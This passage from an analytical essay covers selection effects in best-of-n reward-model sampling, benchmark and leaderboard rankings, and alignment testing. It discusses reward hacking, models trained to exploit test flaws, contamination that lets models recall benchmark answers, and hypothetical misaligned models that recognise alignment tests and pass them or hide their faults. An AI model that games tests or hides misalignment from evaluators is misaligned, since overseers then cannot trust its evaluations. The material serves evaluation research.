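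Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but do not show that error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between the two best explains the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, since independent, light-tailed errors should not cause one. They also accept that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a more powerful search might have found heavy tails in the open reward models.

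The result shows that bad policies exist within a KL limit, but reinforcement learning may not find them. Best-of-n would need a very large n to produce such a policy, because it makes any answer at most n times as likely. For example, making one-in-a-billion outputs appear 1% of the time would take about ten million draws.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, turn this limit into a bound. If the chance of a score above t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), apart from constants, the expected winning score grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). Tails are heavy when θ is below 1. At θ = 0.5, the bound grows ninefold between n = 10 and n = 1,000, compared with a factor of 1.7 for a tail like the normal distribution's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic failure.

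That conclusion means the score cannot become extremely large at a small KL, but it doesn't guarantee quality. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, Thomas and Kwa's earlier theorem shows that the gain in quality still vanishes as n grows. The bound also doesn't cover power-law tails such as t⁻³, which fall more slowly than exp(−t^θ) for any θ above zero.

Zhang and colleagues also trained language models on scores stretched by raising the size of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. They judged the results with a stronger reward model. Its scores rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under a Rényi penalty, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily.

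Stretching the scores this way doesn't change their order, so best-of-n would pick the same answers before and after. The size of the top scores therefore matters to best-of-n only as evidence of quality.

### Checking the top-scored answers

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measure how often the top-ranked answers are actually right. Let Q(u) be the average quality of answers that score higher than a share u of all answers. The expected quality of the winner is then

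V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

They prove that as n grows, V(n) cannot change direction more often than Q(u) does, and that the effect of one more draw depends mainly on the slope of Q near u = 1 − 1/n. A fault that affects only the top 0.1% of answers can change the result of best-of-32 by at most 3.2% of the full range of quality.

In simulations where quality had a fixed range and the score's errors followed a heavier-tailed Student's t distribution, with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, quality began to fall within 512 draws at every correlation tested. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually return to the average. Quality that rises throughout a test may therefore still fall when more answers are drawn.

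Gui and colleagues then used public data with known right answers. The data contain 32 answers per prompt from four language models on five kinds of task, including mathematics, science questions and programming. For each of the 65 combinations of these tasks with 13 reward models, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scored answers with the average accuracy of all 32.

The top four were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all of them on a set of short Python programming problems. Four reward models showed clear harm from selection there:

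| Reward model | Best n | Drop in accuracy from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

These are real declines in quality, because the programs fail tests that other programs pass. For three of the models, any selection made accuracy worse. This happened even with Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, and with Starling, which has light tails if it is the model of the same name and size that Kwa and colleagues examined. In most other combinations, the top-scoring answers were better than average, so the main problem with an imperfect score was that they fell short of the best available answer. However, the data include only 32 answers per prompt, so they cannot show what would happen at n = 1,000.

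A second experiment tested four reward models on two sets of mathematics problems, with n up to 256. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, no decline in accuracy was large enough to distinguish from chance. One reward model, Tulu, failed on the harder problems when it was given only the answer. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell 6.0 percentage points by n = 256, and the 1% of answers that Tulu scored highest were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than average.

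The unfamiliar format, rather than the missing question, may have caused much of this failure. When Gui and colleagues hid the question but kept the usual chat format, the drop was only 0.8 points and could have been chance. If the format was largely responsible, the failure would be closer to the extremal effect than to ordinary noise.

Gui and colleagues also tested whether developers could find a safe n in advance. They used half the data to identify combinations whose top answers were worse than average and to choose a smaller n for them. They then checked those choices on the other half. Compared with always using n = 32, accuracy rose by 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points in the six bad ones. A selection method that doesn't always take the top answer did about as well.

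Checking the top answers did not clearly predict failures better than ranking accuracy, which measures how often a reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one. Given one combination where a smaller n helped and one where it did not, the top-answer measure correctly identified the one where it helped 98% of the time, compared with 97% for ranking accuracy. Ranking accuracy can still mislead. In a simulation where the worst answers had the noisiest scores, one reward model ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time, but selection still caused a decline.

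### When selection favours misaligned answers

The same reasoning applies to misaligned answers as to wrong ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) defines η(s) as the chance that an answer with score s is misaligned. It proves that if η never falls as the score rises, the rate of misaligned answers never falls as n grows, even if the score also tracks something useful. If η never rises with the score, the rate never rises with n.

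Africa and Mani tested this on open models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. For example, some exploited flaws in tests, and others agreed with a user's wrong arithmetic. They used several methods to choose or revise the models' answers, then trained the models further on the results. One method kept the answer with the highest model confidence.

In most cases η varied by less than 10 percentage points between low and high scores. In one model that exploited tests, for example, the rate of misaligned answers ranged only from 47% to 56% across ten equal score groups. Selection alone therefore could not explain the much larger changes in behaviour after training. When Africa and Mani trained models on the models' own answers without any selection, exploitation of tests fell about as much as it did with selection, or more.

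For agreement with wrong arithmetic, however, training on unselected answers lowered the rate by 0.7 percentage points, while training on the most confident answers raised it by 4.2 points. Selecting answers with a separate reward model also raised it. This suggests that selection can favour misaligned answers, but the evidence is limited. Africa and Mani report a statistically significant difference from unselected training for only one method. The results also don't separate the effect of selecting answers from the effect of training on them. The increase averaged 19.8 points across methods in the base versions of two Llama models, while the versions already trained to follow instructions showed almost no change.

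### Penalising large changes in probability

KL takes the logarithm of how much selection raises an answer's probability, so it barely registers a huge increase for a very rare answer. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is much more sensitive to such changes:

χ² = Σ (P(y) − Q(y))² / Q(y).

In the earlier example, producing one-in-a-billion outputs 1% of the time gives a KL of only 0.15 nats but a χ² of about 100,000. Best-of-n has a χ² of n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or about n/2 when n is large, so it would need about 200,000 draws to reach that value.

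Laidlaw and colleagues prove that maximising the score minus a suitable χ² penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true quality. The stronger the correlation between score and quality in the original output, the smaller the penalty can be. The earlier bound for a selector who keeps a top fraction is a special case of the same argument. If score and quality are both measured in standard deviations from their unselected means, and ρ is their correlation, any form of selection satisfies

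average quality ≥ (average score − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ.

Applied to best-of-n with normally distributed scores, this gives the correlation a selector needs to be sure that selection helps.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL (nats) | χ² | Correlation needed to guarantee a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 4.3 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 49 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 0.99 |

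A correlation that seems high can therefore be enough to guarantee a gain from best-of-10 but not from best-of-1,000.

For systems that take many actions in a row, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the situations the system reaches as well as to its actions, because small changes in behaviour can add up to a very different situation. In their experiments, which included language model training, this kind of penalty prevented reward hacking while still allowing improvement on the original behaviour. They found that χ² was less sensitive than KL to the exact strength of the penalty and often gave better results on the true objective.

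Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method can do if it knows only the reward model's average squared error, ε², on unselected answers. Their limit depends on coverage, meaning how readily the language model produces good answers by itself. They measure it with a number C, which is larger when good answers are rarer. If the best possible selection would pick evenly from the top 1% of answers, C is 100. For any selection method, they show that some combination of true quality and reward model leads to a loss, relative to that ideal, of at least

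¼ × √(C × ε²).

If quality runs from 0 to 1, C is 100 and the typical error is 0.04, the unavoidable loss in the worst case is 0.1. Even with an error that small, 1 in 625 answers could be worthless yet get a perfect score from the reward model. Best-of-10 would draw such an answer 1.6% of the time, but best-of-1,000 would draw at least one 80% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can perform well if the developer chooses n carefully and no good answer is too rare, but that the quality of the chosen answer can fall once n is too large.

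Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a χ² penalty when choosing among answers. The ideal version never picks an answer that scores below a threshold t, and it multiplies the original probability of every other answer by an amount proportional to its score minus t. The method approximates this by drawing answers and accepting or rejecting them at random. They prove that the method achieves the best possible worst-case loss, up to constant factors, and that drawing more answers does not eventually make it worse. The developer still has to set the strength of the penalty.

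In the earlier example with one impostor in a hundred, exponential weights, which are best under a KL penalty, gave an average quality of at most 0.42. Weights proportional to the score minus a threshold gave at most 0.81, and equal weights above a cutoff, as in quantilization, gave 0.94. The ranking could differ in a population without impostors, where the highest scores should get more weight.

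Huang and colleagues also found that on grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n with an open reward model called OASST rose and then fell as the reward model's score kept rising. Accuracy did not fall this way with InferenceTimePessimism. Gui and colleagues tested four other reward models on the same set of problems, with up to 256 answers, and found no reliable decline, so the type of task alone doesn't determine whether selection is safe.

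### Tuning selection to the case

Another approach is to find the selection strength at which quality peaks. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues derive conditions under which stronger selection must eventually reduce quality. Their HedgeTune method searches for the best setting, such as the best n in ordinary best-of-n. It also works with Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers so that developers can adjust selection strength smoothly. In their experiments, HedgeTune significantly outperformed standard best-of-n. However, it needs some information about true quality, because scores alone do not show where quality peaks, and the setting it finds may not suit a different task or reward model.

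*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) instead adjusts selection to the shape of the score distribution. It estimates how heavy the tail is with the Hill estimator, which uses the ratios between the largest values. The method behaves more like best-of-n when the tail is light, to find rare good answers, and more conservatively when the tail is heavy, because extreme scores are then more likely to be errors. It shifts between these behaviors by changing its penalty within the Tsallis divergences, a family that includes KL and χ². Hsu and colleagues report better results than fixed methods on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences, across a range of language models and reward models.

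This method's advantage is that it can work without any checked answers. But as with Cunningham's method, a developer cannot tell from the scores alone whether a heavy tail comes from good answers or from errors. Gui and colleagues found that a simple measure of how spread out the top scores were was worse than chance at predicting where a smaller n would help. They did not test Best-of-Tails, which estimates the tail differently, so its reported gains may still hold. Checking even a modest sample of top-scored answers gives a developer more direct evidence about whether to trust them.

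## Choosing models by benchmark and leaderboard scores

Developers and buyers also select whole models, often by their scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a standard marking method. The top-scoring model is usually among the best, but its score tends to overstate its ability. Luck may have raised the score, the model may have seen the test questions during training, or the test may measure something other than ability once scores get high. A larger test reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct for leaked questions or faulty marking.

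### Rebuilt image tests

For almost a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on the same test images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures. This raised the worry that the field had gradually fitted its models to those images. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

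Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models barely changed. The top model on the old ImageNet test fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third. AlexNet, a much older network, stayed in 64th place. Someone who picked a model using the old test would still have picked one of the best.

Luck is far too small to explain this drop, although the regressional effect would also produce lower scores with a similar ranking. The margin of error on the best model's original score was only about 0.3 points. Even if researchers had tried a million equally good models with independent errors, the luckiest would have gained only about 0.8 points. If luck were the cause, a one-point lead on the old test should also have shrunk on the new one. Instead, it grew to 1.1 points on ImageNet and 1.7 on CIFAR-10.

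Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could reproduce the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had collected. They also took the growing leads as evidence against overfitting, since later models had more opportunity to fit the old test. That argument depends on measuring the lead in percentage points. Measured as a ratio of error rates, the best CIFAR-10 model's lead over a much weaker one shrank, because its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weaker model's less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The stable ranking is better evidence because it is the same on either measure.

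### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each test set at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but scores on the private part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

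"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" found little overfitting. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between accuracy on the public and private parts of the test data was under 2 percentage points, and either was about equally likely to be higher. Five competitions had larger gaps. One of them had not split its data properly, and the others had very small test sets or data from only a few people. Among the top 10% of submissions, two of the four largest competitions had gaps of about 1 percentage point, in opposite directions.

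The size of the tests explains much of this. The most popular competition had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test examples. If all the submissions had been equally good, with independent errors, chance would have inflated the top score by at most about 0.4 points. One of the outliers had only 90 test examples, and on a test that small, chance could inflate the top score among just ten such submissions by 8 points. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

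Contestants who use their public scores to guide changes can raise those scores by more than luck alone would. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle physics competition with almost 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score and reached first place. It finished eighth on the private test, so its public score was misleading, but its entry was still one of the best.

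### Publishing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on the Arena and published only the one they preferred. For January to March 2025, the researchers counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Including the Arena's leaderboard for vision models brought Meta's total to 43. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the Arena.

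Suppose a company tests n equally good versions of a model, and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard error of s. On average, the highest score exceeds true quality by m_n × s, where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For ten versions, the excess is about 1.5 standard errors.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues gives an idea of s. They entered the same model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if these are 95% margins. The next table uses a standard error of 11 and adds a rival company that tests only one model, which is truly 15 points better.

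| Versions tested | Expected excess (standard errors) | Expected excess (Arena points) | Chance of outscoring the better rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 34% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 56% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 71% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 79% |

When a company picks the highest-scoring of its own versions, the optimizer's curse makes the winner's score overstate its quality, but the choice is still sound. The practice becomes a problem when buyers compare companies that tested different numbers of versions, because their scores are biased by different amounts. A company with enough attempts will usually outrank a slightly better rival. The difference in quality may be small, since even a true lead of 22 points means winning only 53% of votes, but it can still decide which company ranks first.

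Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice. In their main text, testing 20 versions raises the best score by about 50 points, but a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten versions. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on how much the scores vary, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That implies a standard error of about 5 points, roughly half the figure in the table, as expected with about four times as many votes.

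LMArena also argued that any substantial gain must come from finding a better model, which is what a leaderboard is for. The simulated 50-point gain could be mostly real. Gaining that much by picking the best of 20 versions means that their scores have a standard deviation of about 27. If luck contributes a standard error of only 11, the versions must also differ in quality, and about 42 of the 50 points would be true improvement.

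According to LMArena, the bias quickly disappears as new users vote. But if the old votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones leaves 60% of the original excess. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena planned to label its released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena had earlier stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison pointed out that this doesn't address the main objection, which is that the company can use the private scores to decide which model to release.

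### Hidden versions on fixed benchmarks

On a fixed benchmark, versions of the same model answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so extra attempts add less luck. If the errors in any two versions' scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess for equally good versions becomes

m_n × s × √(1 − ρ).

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) shows that the right value of ρ is easy to get wrong. Versions of one small model had a correlation of 0.90 across all questions in two benchmarks, but only 0.46 when a leaderboard averaged the two benchmark scores. The average gives both benchmarks equal weight, and most of the luck in it comes from the smaller benchmark, where the versions differed more. With 27 versions, the expected excess would be 1.5 standard errors for a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.6 for a correlation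 of 0.90.

Since outsiders rarely know how many versions a company tried, Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden attempts there could have been before chance could explain a published lead. In their examples, 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. In 391 of the 394 pairs of neighbouring models they examined on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to rule out chance, even if nobody had tried any hidden versions. This is little evidence about models far apart in the ranking, but it means that placing first rather than second is often almost no evidence that a model is better.

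### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs from public software projects. A model solves a task if its fix passes hidden tests, most of which came from the project's developers. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty tasks from a larger set, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

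One reason was that the tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests require unstated details, such as a particular function name. Others check for features that were not part of the task.

Those flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. Below that level, a higher score mostly means that a model fixed more ordinary bugs. Near the top, there is an extremal effect because a model can pass most of the remaining tasks only by guessing or remembering what the original developers did.

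The other reason was that models had seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, it mentioned in its reasoning a setting that was not specified in the task but is described in the software's later release notes. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2 points of the score, slightly more than the best score's 6-point rise over the previous six months, although earlier models may have solved some of them too.

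OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests so lenient that incomplete fixes pass. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that others require class names that the model would have to guess or remember. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

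### Rankings on fresh and private tests

If every model has seen the test questions to a similar extent, all the scores are too high but the ranking holds. Xiao and Cheng (2026) tested this in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* by comparing 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The ranking from newly written questions was also similar, with a correlation of 0.972.

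The same method did detect cheating. Xiao and Cheng added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. When scoring switched to reworded mathematics questions, one fell 17 places and another fell 10. A much smaller experiment in *CoEval* (2026) shows that memorising test questions can change which model scores higher. After memorising 200 science questions, a model with only half a billion parameters scored 100% on them, compared with 84.5% for GPT-4o mini. On fresh questions, it scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%.

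The public models that Xiao and Cheng compared date from around 2023 and 2024, and the method can miss models trained on reworded questions. A high correlation across models of very different ability is also weak evidence about the order of the top few. However, newer evidence is consistent with the earlier result. In *GIM* (2026), the estimated abilities of 47 model configurations were nearly the same on public and private questions, with a correlation of about 0.97.

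*BenchChecker* (2026) describes a method for identifying tasks whose solutions were probably in a model's training data. Removing those tasks from SWE-bench Verified lowered the scores of the ten leading entries by up to 11.8% in relative terms. The loss was over 20% on bugs that would take a person one to four hours to fix, but under 10% on those that would take less than an hour. Higher-scoring models lost less, though one would expect them to lose more if memory explained their lead. The analysis covers entries up to October 2025, before the scores that led OpenAI to abandon the benchmark.

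Public scores may rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on tests that included PortBench, a private benchmark in which models rewrite software in another programming language.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
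| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

The order is the same, but the gap between first and last grows from 8 points to 37. DeepSeek's model appeared to be about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but it was about eight months behind on a set that CAISI had fixed in advance. Leaked questions are only one possible reason for these differences, since PortBench also tests a different skill and DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks that suited it.

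*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 forum post, found a similar difference across 17 benchmarks. Models that anyone can download were 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. According to the post, luck may make closed models seem further ahead, because more of them are tested and the first model to pass a threshold tends to be a lucky one. But that would not explain the larger gap on private benchmarks unless the imbalance in the number of models tested is also larger there.

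These comparisons show that a model's lead on a public test can be much larger or smaller than its real advantage. They do not show that models with higher public scores are generally worse, as they would be if the extremal effect were at its most harmful. The clear reversals come from models that someone deliberately trained on the test.

Training on material similar to a benchmark also raises scores, even without copying any of its questions. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in one model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the Arena itself. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt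 (2026) gave every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it, which made rankings from different benchmarks agree much more closely. This method removes the advantage of more preparation for the benchmark, but it measures a model's potential rather than how well it works as sold.

### Fresh questions, full reporting and a final test

New questions are the most direct remedy for leaks. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) regularly adds new text and measures how well models predict it. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) uses newly written programming tasks and keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. New questions can differ in difficulty from old ones, so people choosing a model should compare scores on the same new set, not new scores with old ones. In Xiao and Cheng's data, rewording one benchmark lowered accuracy by about 21 points even for models that had not trained on the test.

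Private tests are hard to trust because outsiders cannot check whether they are fair. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping the questions private but publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. They also warn that testing a model through a company's servers sends the company the questions, which it could store and use in training. CAISI avoided this when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro by running the model on processors it rented.

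Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena deal with luck by publishing every score, including those of private versions, and by limiting how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. A buyer who knows how many versions a company tried can use the formula above to estimate the most that luck is likely to have added to the best score. Subtracting that whole amount would usually overcorrect, because the formula assumes that the versions are equally good.

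If the company retests the winning version on new tasks, it doesn't need to estimate how much selection inflated the first score. For example, if ten versions each truly solve 80% of tasks and their errors are independent, the best score on a 500-task benchmark would be about 82.8%. If the company then ran only that version on 500 new tasks, its expected score would be 80%.

Roelofs and colleagues doubt that limiting the reuse of test sets makes much difference in ordinary machine learning. Their evidence comes mostly from tests with thousands of examples, while coding benchmarks often have only a few hundred tasks. Using a test only once matters a great deal when it is as small as the private set of *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, which has 76 tasks. The score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of almost 6 points, and the best of ten equally good models would score about 9 points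 too high if their errors were independent.

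## Choosing models by alignment tests

A model that passes an alignment test is usually more likely to be aligned than one picked at random, but how much more likely depends on what the developer did with the models that failed. An alignment test is any evaluation meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls such tests "still nascent" in *Investigating models for misalignment*. Unlike a capability test, which measures what a model can do, an alignment test has to determine whether the model will misbehave.

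### Discarding the models that fail

In 2025 an alignment researcher argued for saving the test until the end of training and discarding any model that fails. In the researcher's example, a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, but most are bad, so only 10% of attempts succeed. The test is right 90% of the time for both aligned and misaligned models. Out of 100 attempts, 9 of the 10 aligned models pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

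The general rule is

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a pass indicates alignment. Here the odds start at 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so a pass makes them even. If only 1% of attempts were aligned and the ratio were 2, a pass would raise the chance of alignment from 1% to about 2%. The argument for retraining therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks aligned models are very rare or good tests are very hard to build.

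Retraining can also be expensive. In the main example, only 18% of attempts pass, so the developer needs between five and six attempts on average. If it could afford only three, there would be a 55% chance that all three would fail. It might then be tempted to release a failed model anyway, although such a model has only a 1.2% chance of being aligned.

If the attempts are independent, every model takes the same test, and the developer knows the base rate, the number of failures before a pass doesn't change the probability that the passing model is aligned. But real attempts share researchers, data and methods, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer's methods work. If they do, 20% of attempts produce an aligned model, and if they don't, none do. The overall rate is still 10%, but each failure is evidence that the methods don't work.

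| Failed attempts before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 3% |

The test is as informative as before, since a pass still multiplies the odds of alignment by nine, but the starting odds are lower. A developer who always retrains until a model passes will end up with an aligned model 35% of the time, because even hopeless methods eventually produce a model that passes by luck.

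Failures are useful if the developer learns from them. A reply to the 2025 argument recommends that developers identify the training ideas that keep producing failures and drop those ideas, instead of drawing from the same list each time.

### Training against the test

According to the 2025 argument, the test will probably help much less if training penalizes models for failing it. Suppose every misaligned model that fails is only a small adjustment away from a misaligned model that passes. Training will probably find that adjustment, since it is easier than making the model aligned. All the models then pass, and 10% of them are aligned, the same share as without the test. This is a plausible guess rather than a mathematical result, because nobody can be sure what path training will take.

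The argument used the analogy of someone who wants to give a large sum of money to a French speaker and tests people by asking them to translate a sentence. If they stop strangers in the street, the first person who can translate it probably speaks French. But if they put up a poster announcing the test and the prize, the first person to arrive may have just looked up the answer.

The reply's objection is that training on a test can change the base rate as well as the test. The product of the two is what matters, as the following invented cases show.

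| Effect of training on the test | Models aligned before testing | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Models aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the test is saved for the end | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| The test becomes useless and alignment does not improve | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Alignment improves a little and the test gets much worse | 20% | 2 | 33% |
| Alignment improves a lot and the test gets much worse | 60% | 1.5 | 69% |

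In the last case, the developer is better off with a test that has lost most of its power. According to the reply, this is most likely early in training, when a model is too weak to fool the test and good behaviour learned then might persist. The same test could be easy to fool by the end of training. The reply also warns that a badly chosen test could push the ratio below 1, making a pass evidence against alignment. For instance, if the test rewards a model for admitting few mistakes, a mostly aligned model that reports its small faults will do worse than a dishonest one that reports none.

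Many developers would look at why a model failed, revise it and test it again, rather than start over or build the test into training. In the example, 81 of every 100 first attempts are misaligned models that fail. If every revision only hides the problem, 10% of the finished models are aligned, but if half of the revisions fix it, about 50% are, which is about the same as with retraining. So the case against revising models depends on how often revisions fix the problem.

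In an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*) used AI agents to search for training methods that would raise a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once. They did this for ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents tried one method after another and kept improving the scores. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in simulated conversations lasting several turns, and in models up to 4.7 times larger, even though repeatedly selecting for higher scores should teach a model to pass the tests without becoming safer.

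These results are evidence against the assumption that training on a test leaves everything else unchanged. But they concern failures that public benchmarks already measure well, and the extra checks looked for the same failures. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test might also have passed those checks.

### Pass marks and highest scores

A developer who takes the first model to reach a fixed mark applies less selection pressure than one who raises the mark or compares many models and keeps the highest scorer. For example, suppose the test gives a numerical score, and the scores of aligned and misaligned models follow normal curves with the same spread but different averages. Suppose also that the pass mark is midway between the two averages and that the test is again right 90% of the time on each kind of model.

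Now suppose that 1% of all attempts are misaligned models that recognise the test and always get the top score. Like the impostors in the earlier example, they are rare among all candidates but common among the best-looking ones. The next table shows what happens as the developer raises the mark.

| Aligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned, no test recognition | Chance that a passing model is aligned, 1% recognise the test |
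|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 48% |
| 50% | 91% | 77% |
| 10% | 99% | 50% |
| 1% | over 99.9% | 9% |

Raising the pass mark moderately helps whether or not some models recognise the test, because it removes ordinary misaligned models much faster than aligned ones. Setting it very high helps only if no model recognises the test. If some models do, a very high mark rejects nearly all the others.

If the developer keeps the original mark and takes the first model that reaches it, that model has a 48% chance of being aligned, however many attempts it takes. The highest scorer out of 10 has a 52% chance of being aligned. The highest scorer out of 100 has only a 36% chance of being aligned, and a 63% chance of being a model that recognised the test. Without such models, the highest scorer out of 100 would have a 98% chance of being aligned.

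Developers are unlikely to train 100 leading models from scratch to compare them, but comparing many versions of one model is cheaper, as Meta's 27 private entries on Chatbot Arena showed. Versions from the same training run may all share a hidden fault, in which case choosing among them cannot remove it.

### Tests with different blind spots

Adding a second test is safer than raising the pass mark on the first, as long as the two tests make different mistakes. If their errors are independent and each test is right 90% of the time, each pass multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by nine. A model with a 50% chance of being aligned after passing one test has a 90% chance after passing both. If the two tests always give the same result, the chance stays at 50%.

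Most pairs of tests probably fall in between. Suppose that 5% of misaligned models can pass every test of a certain kind, and that other errors are independent. A model that passes two such tests then has a 63% chance of being aligned. A third test of the same kind lowers this to 62%, because it rejects some aligned models but hardly any of the remaining misaligned ones. A different kind of test would help the developer more, such as one that examines a model's internal workings or its behaviour in real use.

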